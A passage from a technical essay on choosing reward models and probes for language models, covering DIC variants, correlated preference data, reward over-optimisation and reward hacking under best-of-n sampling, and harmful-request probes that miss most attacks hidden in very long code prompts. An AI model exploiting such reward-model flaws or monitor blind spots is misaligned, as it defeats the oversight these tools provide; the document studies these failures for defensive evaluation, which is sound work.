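DIC favours the first candidate by 963, although it fits worse, because it started from a network that knew nothing about the preferences.

In *Deviance Information Criteria for Missing Data Models* (2006), Celeux, Forbes and colleagues traced negative values of $p_D$ in mixture models to the same cause, a posterior mean that falls between peaks. One of their alternatives uses the posterior mode instead of the mean, so the penalty cannot be negative when the prior is flat. This alternative suits neural networks because training with weight decay already searches for a mode. Another alternative averages the probability of each observation over the draws. According to Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh,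 its penalty levels off as useless mixture components are added, so it underestimates the complexity of large models.

A team could also average each response's score over the draws. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, so $p_D$ then cannot be negative. But this DIC would describe an ensemble that averages its members' scores, whereas most teams deploy a single network.

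### A DIC that never averages parameters

In May 2026 Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh proposed a version of DIC that needs no plug-in value:

$$\text{DIC}_i = \bar D + p_V, \qquad p_V = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}\big[D(\theta)\big].$$

Here $p_V$ is the variance-based penalty that R2WinBUGS uses, and the subscript in $\text{DIC}_i$ stands for "invariant". Both terms of $\text{DIC}_i$ depend only on the deviances of the draws. Two sets of weights that give the same function have the same deviance, so $\text{DIC}_i$ is the same whichever one the sampler visits.

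In a regular model with $k$ parameters and plenty of data, the deviance of a posterior draw exceeds the minimum by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The variance of the deviance is therefore $2k$, and half of it equals the number of parameters. Gelman and colleagues had already proposed half the variance as a penalty, but they added it to the deviance at the posterior mean, so their version fails along with the original.

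The main test used factor analysis, which explains several measurements of a person with one hidden trait. Each measurement has a loading that links it to the trait, and reversing the sign of all the loadings leaves the fit unchanged. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh simulated 1,200 datasets, each with six measurements of 400 or 800 people, and fitted an 18-parameter model to each dataset.

| Penalty | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
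|---|---|---|---|
| $p_D$ | −1,307.1 | −9,450.1 | 18.2 |
| $p_V$ | 19.0 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| WAIC's penalty | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.4 |

They ran four Markov chains per dataset from random starting points. In 1,065 datasets the chains settled on different signs, and those were exactly the datasets with a negative $p_D$. That count is close to what chance would give, since four chains with random signs disagree seven times out of eight. More data made the failure worse, because the meaningless average fits each extra person badly. With the strongest loadings, DIC typically differed from WAIC by about 2,500 for 400 people and 5,200 for 800.

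A second simulation is relevant to the criticism that DIC favours overfitted models. It used growth mixture models, which sort people into classes with different trajectories over time. The data came from two classes, and $p_D$ became negative only for models with three or four classes. A negative penalty lowers DIC, so the error favoured the overfitted models. The error came from the posterior mean, not from using the data twice. When the two true classes were well separated, $\text{DIC}_i$ ranked the correct model above a larger one in 94% to 100% of datasets, compared with 84% to 96% for WAIC.

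In *When the DIC Goes Negative*, Xiao recommends still computing the original penalty, $p_D$, because a negative value is a warning that the posterior means cannot be trusted. A positive value is weaker evidence that they can be, because a sampler that never leaves one peak of the posterior will produce a sensible average and a positive $p_D$.

### What the repair leaves unsolved for networks

$\text{DIC}_i$ removes the problem of equivalent weights. For a LoRA adapter, it depends only on the product $BA$. Mirror-image peaks of the posterior have the same deviances, so a sampler that explores just one of them still gives the right value. But a team still needs posterior draws for the trained weights.

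Estimating $p_V$ also takes more draws, because a variance is harder to estimate than a mean. If the posterior is normal, the standard error of $p_V$ from $S$ independent draws is about $p_V\sqrt{2/S}$. With 4,000 draws, that is about half a unit for the 18-parameter model but 22 units for a reward model with 1,000 effective parameters, which would be larger than most differences between candidates. Reducing it to 1 unit would take about 2 million draws. The mean deviance of the same reward model has a standard error of only 0.7 with 4,000 draws.

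Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh's proof that $\text{DIC}_i$ approaches WAIC as the data grow also assumes a regular model. If an adapter has rank 8 but the best update needs only rank 2, many settings of the surplus columns and rows give exactly the same update, and these settings form continuous surfaces instead of separate peaks. Such a model is not regular, so the proof does not cover it, although Watanabe's theory of WAIC does. The growth mixture results are encouraging because the models with surplus classes were also irregular, but those models had at most 28 parameters.

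The new penalty also doesn't help when a model can fit any labels. In the earlier example with ten random labels and 20 features, a prior standard deviation of 100 gave a DIC of 0.52, compared with 13.86 for coin-flipping. $\text{DIC}_i$ is hardly better, at 0.64, because its penalty also relies on the deviance varying between draws. A large network fine-tuned until it fits almost every training pair has the same problem.

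### Approximate posteriors for reward models

Researchers who want uncertainty estimates for large models usually approximate the posterior. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) did this for a reward model with 70 million parameters. After ordinary training, they applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights only. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the loss determines the variance, which is small in directions where the loss rises steeply. This gave them a mean and a variance for the score of each response.

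Yang and colleagues used the variance to combat reward hacking. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a system generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the system is more likely to keep a response that the reward model scores too highly. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from each score. They judged the chosen responses with a larger reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. Without the penalty, quality began to fall at large $n$, and with it, quality fell less. They did not use the posterior to choose between reward models.

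One could compute DIC from this approximation. The normal distribution is centred on one set of trained weights, so the average of the weights is itself a working model. If we treat the loss as quadratic around it, $p_D$ is roughly the effective dimension used for linear reward heads, except that the curvature is measured at the trained weights instead of at even odds. That curvature vanishes when the model is confident and correct on every training pair, and so does the penalty. The calculation also assumes that training reached the peak of the posterior. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model without weight decay, so their training did not maximize the posterior that a normal prior would give.

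The penalty would also depend on how the curvature matrix is approximated, so two teams could fit the same reward model and get different penalties. For 6 million LoRA parameters, the full matrix has 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues (2023) approximated it with a separate block for each layer. A simpler approximation that ignored all correlations between weights did not consistently improve predictions.

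That paper also comes closest to selecting a large language model on its training data alone. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on commonsense questions and set the strength of the prior by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood. On one of the six tasks, a small version of Winogrande, this cut the average test loss from 3.15 to 0.60, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. But they tuned only one kind of setting in a question-answering model, and had no comparable method for deciding when to stop training, which they noted is difficult, if not impossible, without a validation set.

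*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) uses a training objective to decide which rank directions an adapter needs. It fits a normal approximation with a separate variance for each direction, then prunes the directions that contribute little. The restricted form of the approximation breaks most of the symmetry between equivalent adapters. However, *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that a simple approximation can settle between equivalent peaks of the posterior, and that preventing this improves both the predictions and the fit to the true posterior.

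Methods of this kind usually make predictions by drawing several adapters and averaging their probabilities, as described in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods. WAIC suits these averaged predictions better than DIC does.

A popular alternative is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds, then average their scores or use the lowest. In experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024), an ensemble beat a single reward model at best-of-$n$ sampling, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved results further. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who warn that all the members can overrate the same response.

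Treating the members of an ensemble as posterior draws, which they are not, could make DIC's penalty far too small. For example, the loss of a linear reward head with ridge regularization has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights. All members then have the same deviance, and both $p_D$ and $p_V$ are zero, however many weights the head has. The members of an ensemble of fine-tuned networks do differ, but their spread reflects random choices made in training as well as the uncertainty left by the data.

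Averaging weights can still work when the models start from the same pretrained network. Yang and colleagues cite Ramé and colleagues, who averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models and got better results than with a conventional ensemble. The averaged model can be deployed, but computing DIC from it would still require draws whose spread matched the posterior.

The variational method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (February 2026) gives each pair a distribution over its preference probability and avoids weights. The reward model reads a few example comparisons before it scores a new pair, so a user can change its standards without retraining it. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A small model trained in mathematics with this reward model solved 53.8% of a set of test problems, compared with 50.4%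 when the reward came from checking answers.

The width of that distribution can't replace a posterior over weights. For a single pair taken alone, the training objective is minimized at a concentration of $2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples shown and $\lambda$ is a tuning constant. With $N=8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that value is 82 whether the model was trained on a thousand pairs or a million. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by comparing results on evaluation data. No published study appears to have used any of these posteriors to choose among reward models.

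### Correlated comparisons

Even an exact posterior would give the wrong penalty if the likelihood counted the same evidence several times, which can easily happen with preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a clear example. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,000 training prompts therefore yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

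When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on it eight times. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into one training step and averaged their losses. The overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved considerably.

We can calculate how much the pair count overstates the evidence in a simple case. Suppose an annotator ranks $K$ equally good responses in random order. The number of comparisons a given response wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $K-1$, so its variance is $(K^2-1)/12$. If its $K-1$ comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be $(K-1)/4$. The ratio is

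$$\frac{(K^2-1)/12}{(K-1)/4} = \frac{K+1}{3}.$$

For a linear reward head, the noise that each weight absorbs is inflated by this factor, while $p_D$ stays at about one per weight. DIC then adds 2 units per weight in every row of this table:

| Responses ranked | Pairs per prompt | Correct penalty per weight | Chance that DIC admits a useless feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.3 | 27% |
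| 9 | 36 | 6.7 | 44% |

$\text{DIC}_i$ has the same fault, because the posterior itself is too narrow.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes averaging the losses within each prompt as typical practice. Averaging prevents prompts with many responses from dominating the training, but it makes DIC's penalty too large if the deviance is computed from the averaged losses. With four responses per prompt, the correct penalty on that scale is 0.56 per weight, but DIC adds 2. In this simple case, the right divisor for the total loss of a prompt with $K$ responses is $(K+1)/3$, which is 1.67 for four responses, whereas averaging divides by 6.

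Comparisons by the same annotator are also correlated. Suppose half of all annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. If ten randomly chosen annotators each judge 100 pairs, the share of choices that favor the longer response has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 choices as independent gives 1.5 points. The 1,000 choices estimate the share among all annotators about as precisely as one choice from each of 57 randomly chosen people would.

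The InstructGPT researchers tested how accurately a reward model predicts the preferences of annotators who supplied none of its training data. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained on labels from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. DIC assumes that new labels come from the same source as the old ones, so it cannot predict this kind of drop.

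### New pairs for old prompts

*Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) compares two versions of DIC for data that come in clusters, such as pupils in schools or comparisons by annotators. A model may give each cluster its own unobserved quantity, for example an annotator's personal taste for long answers. Conditional DIC treats these tastes as parameters and estimates how well the model predicts new choices by the same annotators. Marginal DIC first averages the likelihood over the possible tastes and estimates how well the model predicts the choices of new annotators.

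The two versions can favour different models. The conditional version has a lower mean deviance and usually a much larger $p_D$, and its penalty is a poor approximation when the number of clusters grows with the data. Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal version as the default, but users of BUGS, JAGS and Stan typically get the conditional one, often without realising they have a choice. Merkle and colleagues also show that conditional WAIC corresponds to leaving out one observation at a time, and marginal WAIC to leaving out a whole cluster.

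For reward models, prompts are the more important clusters, because a team rarely needs more predictions about prompts it has already labelled. But a fine-tuned network has no prompt-specific parameters to average over, since what it memorises about one prompt is spread across weights that it uses for all of them. DIC, $\text{DIC}_i$ and WAIC computed pair by pair therefore all estimate how well the network would predict fresh labels for old prompts. To estimate how well it predicts for new prompts, a team needs cross-validation with folds grouped by prompt.

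$\text{DIC}_i$ may be more useful for small reward heads with annotator effects. If each annotator labels many prompts and several annotators label each prompt, a model with effects for both does not split into independent pieces. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh point out that marginal WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation are undefined for such models, whereas $\text{DIC}_i$ requires only the total deviance of each draw. The team would still have to average the likelihood over all the annotator and prompt effects at once, which is hard to compute even when the head has few weights.

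## When a model is used on data unlike its training data

DIC, WAIC and ordinary cross-validation all estimate how well a model predicts new data from the same source as its training data. Even a perfect estimate can favour the wrong model, because reward models and probes are often used on different data. Optimising a language model with a reward model changes the responses that the reward model has to score. A deployed probe is used on text from users and on topics that are missing from its training set.

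We can split the average loss in use into three parts:

$$L_{\text{use}} = L_{\text{train}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{source}}-L_{\text{train}})}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{use}}-L_{\text{source}})}_{\text{change of data}}$$

DIC's penalty estimates the optimism, which is how far the average training loss falls below the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. For a model of fixed size, the optimism becomes negligible as the training set grows. The change in expected loss when the data come from a different distribution need not shrink, and a complexity penalty does not estimate it.

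For example, suppose no training response exceeds 400 words and annotators tend to prefer longer responses. One candidate reward model rewards length without limit, and another stops rewarding it at 400 words. If they are otherwise the same, they give identical scores to every training response, so they tie on DIC, WAIC and cross-validation however many pairs the team collects. But a language model optimised against the first candidate may learn to write 3,000-word answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention having seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

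### What optimisation does to a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this problem. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each smaller model by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling.

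The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised language model from the original, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the whole gain has gone.

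Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to responses outside the training distribution, where a high score no longer indicates quality. Random error in the scores would not produce it. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the quality, half of the apparent gain from optimisation is real, and true quality keeps rising with the score. Overfitting to a finite sample adds roughly this kind of error.

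A reward model can be almost perfect on its source distribution and still fail under optimisation. Suppose it gives its highest scores to one kind of bad response, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original language model's outputs. About 2 in 1,000 comparisons include such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice with a thousand held-out pairs. Best-of-16 sampling picks one of these responses 1.6% of the time, but the rate rises to 63% for best-of-1,000 and 98% for best-of-4,000. Low error on the source distribution therefore does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the best quality achievable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lists Fluri and colleagues among the earlier researchers who traced over-optimisation to a change in the data.

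Collecting more comparisons from the original source improves the reward model slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked on 128 new prompts. The peak score rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but under either formula each further gain takes many times more data.

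Their theory also suggests that the divergence optimisation can safely reach grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats. In the theory, each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise between responses, yet the formula still fits them well.

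### Benchmark scores and results in use

Despite these problems, scores on fixed comparisons are informative when optimisation is mild. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from a set of standard tasks. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

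Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The researchers trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. Three of them show the contrast most clearly:

| Starting point of the reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, trained for one epoch | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, trained for three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
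| Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The language model scored 54.1 before reinforcement learning. The two Tulu reward models had the same training data and learning rate, but one was trained for two more epochs (passes through the data). The extra epochs lowered its benchmark score by 5.8 points, probably through overfitting, but lowered the language model's score after reinforcement learning by only half a point. The Llama reward model had the best benchmark score of the 17 but hardly improved the language model. The researchers attribute this to the reward model starting from a different family of models than the language model it was training. Other reward models did worse than expected from their benchmark scores because their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the change of data mattered much more than overfitting.

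The figures may understate over-optimisation, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. But earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of reinforcement learning.

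A benchmark's ranking of reward models can also change when the test pairs change. Luo, Cao and colleagues (*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, 2026) compared ten reward models on pairs of responses chosen because the models disagreed about them. They took 1,000 prompts with five responses each and, for every two reward models, selected the ten response pairs on which those models disagreed most, which gave 450 pairs in total. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response in each pair was better, and on a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

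Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the *RewardBench 2* table with a score of 84.1, came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. An older and larger model from the same developer, with a benchmark score of 75.8, came first with 91.6%. These percentages cover only pairs on which two reward models strongly disagreed. One model is right and the other wrong on each pair, so the average across the ten models is about 50%, and the last-placed model could still be right on most ordinary pairs. The ranking may also depend on how the pairs were selected. The selection method rescales each model's scores by their highest and lowest values, so a few extreme scores can change which disagreements count as strong.

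### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sometimes the data stay the same but the task changes. Teams use reward models to filter training data, for instance by keeping the best 30% of responses across thousands of prompts. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which pairwise training does not ensure. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves DIC and held-out loss unchanged but can change which responses the team keeps.

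*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect with reward models trained on human ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned to match both the average rating for a prompt and the differences between its responses. The other learned only the differences. On 1,123 new prompts, the second version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753. But when each version was used to keep the 30% of responses it scored highest, the responses kept by the second version were rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4, and they were worse with all five random seeds. Choosing by pairwise accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse filter.

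It is still unclear whether the difference matters for the final language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned some language models on data filtered with the original scores and others on data filtered with scores that had each prompt's average subtracted. They detected no difference between the results, although subtracting the averages had lowered the ratings of the kept responses for all six of their main reward models.

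### Probes on longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues found that the performance of their cyberattack probes changed greatly on long prompts. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, because training on both cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and were mostly computer code, with a harmful request before, after or between the blocks of code.

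| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the prompt, using learned weights. On short attacks, the ordinary attention probe was almost as good as the windowed version that Kramár and colleagues selected, but on long attacks its miss rate was 85 percentage points higher. Neither a more accurate complexity penalty nor more held-out short prompts would have revealed this.

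The cause is that averaging over a long prompt dilutes a harmful request. A request of 1,000 tokens makes up only about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. But taking a maximum gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe that used maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts.

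The validation data contained no long prompts either. Kramár and colleagues found that the random seed with the best test result was often much better than the one they chose by validation loss. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap. Attention probes performed very well on public datasets where the training data matched the data in use, so an ordinary comparison would have been a reasonable guide there.

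### Weighting the training data towards its use

Statisticians have a reply to the complaint that these criteria are tied to the wrong source. If a team knows how the data will change, it can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new data. Shimodaira proposed this for changes in the inputs in 2000, and Ackermann and colleagues apply it to reward models. If $\pi_0$ is the language model that wrote the training responses and $\pi_1$ is the optimised one, a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$ has the weight

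$$w = \frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_1(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight makes the expected total loss equal to that on the same number of new pairs from $\pi_1$. As the data grow, a reward model trained this way will approach the best one for the optimised model's responses. Ordinary training may not, even with unlimited data, because it finds the best reward model for the original responses. The two can differ only if no candidate gives the true preference probabilities everywhere, since a candidate that did would be best for both.

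The argument behind DIC's penalty also works for the weighted deviance $D_w$. It gives the criterion

$$D_w(\hat\theta_w) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(J_w^{-1}I_w),$$

where $\hat\theta_w$ minimises the weighted deviance. This is the Takeuchi criterion with the curvature $J$ and slope variance $I$ of the weighted loss. A pair's weight enters $J_w$ once but enters $I_w$ squared. In the simplest case, where the model is correct and the weights are unrelated to the features, the penalty is $2k$ times the mean squared weight. Putting the weights into the likelihood and computing DIC as usual would give a penalty of only about $2k$, because $p_D$ would stay near $k$.

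The criterion requires several things:

- The team must know the weights. For reward models it can calculate them, because both language models provide probabilities for any response.
- People must judge a given pair in the same way before and after the change.
- The training data must include every kind of example that will occur in use.
- There must be enough examples with large weights.

A change in the mix of topics a probe sees can meet these requirements. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 labelled requests concern programming, and the team expects this to rise to 50%. Programming requests then get a weight of 10 and the others 0.53. The mean squared weight is 5.3, so the 1,000 examples are about as informative as 190 from the new mixture, which is a substantial loss but still leaves usable data. Weighting could not have helped with the long prompts, because the training data contained none.

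Language models meet the third requirement in principle, since they give every possible response some probability. The fourth is harder to meet, and optimisation quickly makes it more so. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that accurate weighting usually takes about $e^{\text{KL}}$ examples, and that far fewer are not enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this into a single necessary and sufficient condition. A pair contains two responses, so its divergence is twice that of a single response.

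For best-of-$n$ sampling, a response that scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the original responses has weight $nF^{n-1}$. The mean squared weight for a pair is therefore $\big(n^2/(2n-1)\big)^2$. Dividing the number of original pairs by this figure gives roughly the number of new pairs they are worth.

| Responses sampled ($n$) | Divergence per pair, in nats | Pairs needed, $e^{\text{KL}}$ | What 100,000 old pairs are worth |
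|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 19,000 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 39 | 1,500 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 570 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 11.8 | 136,000 | 0.4 |
| 60,000 | 20.0 | 490 million | almost nothing |

The third column gives only the scale at which the estimate begins to work. Distinguishing two similar reward models takes many times that amount. Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder still, because Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. Small changes add up over a long response. If optimisation raises the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.05, the log-probability of a 200-token response rises by 10 nats and that of a pair by 20, as in the last row.

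With too few pairs, the weighted deviance is noisy and also tends to be too low, which makes the reward model look better than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the weights then usually add up to much less than they should, because the examples with the largest weights are missing. Dividing by the sum of the weights does not solve the problem, because the estimate then measures deviance on the familiar responses, which the optimised language model rarely produces.

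Ackermann and colleagues discuss flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. For best-of-16 sampling, taking square roots increases the effective sample size of 100,000 pairs from about 1,500 to 4,900. But the flattened weights correspond to sampling about 8.5 responses instead of 16, so a team using them measures performance under milder optimisation than it plans to use. Ackermann and colleagues used weighting to train reward models, not to choose among them, and retrained the reward model at intervals as the language model changed. Their method produced better language models than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It also penalised divergence from the original language model, which helps to limit the weights.

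Choosing among reward models adds another complication, because each candidate leads to a different optimised language model and so needs its own weights. The candidate that rewards length without limit has to be judged on long responses, which would be rare for the other candidate. The two weighted scores would therefore apply to different data, and the difference between them would not show which candidate leads to better responses.

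A team can avoid weighting by collecting new labels as the responses change. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to $\log k$. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead describes how to keep adapting the reward model to the language model's current responses during training. After best-of-64 sampling, 100 newly labelled pairs of the selected responses are about as useful for choosing a reward model as 100,000 reweighted old pairs. To test directly which reward model leads to better responses, a team could have annotators compare the responses that each candidate selects for the same prompts.
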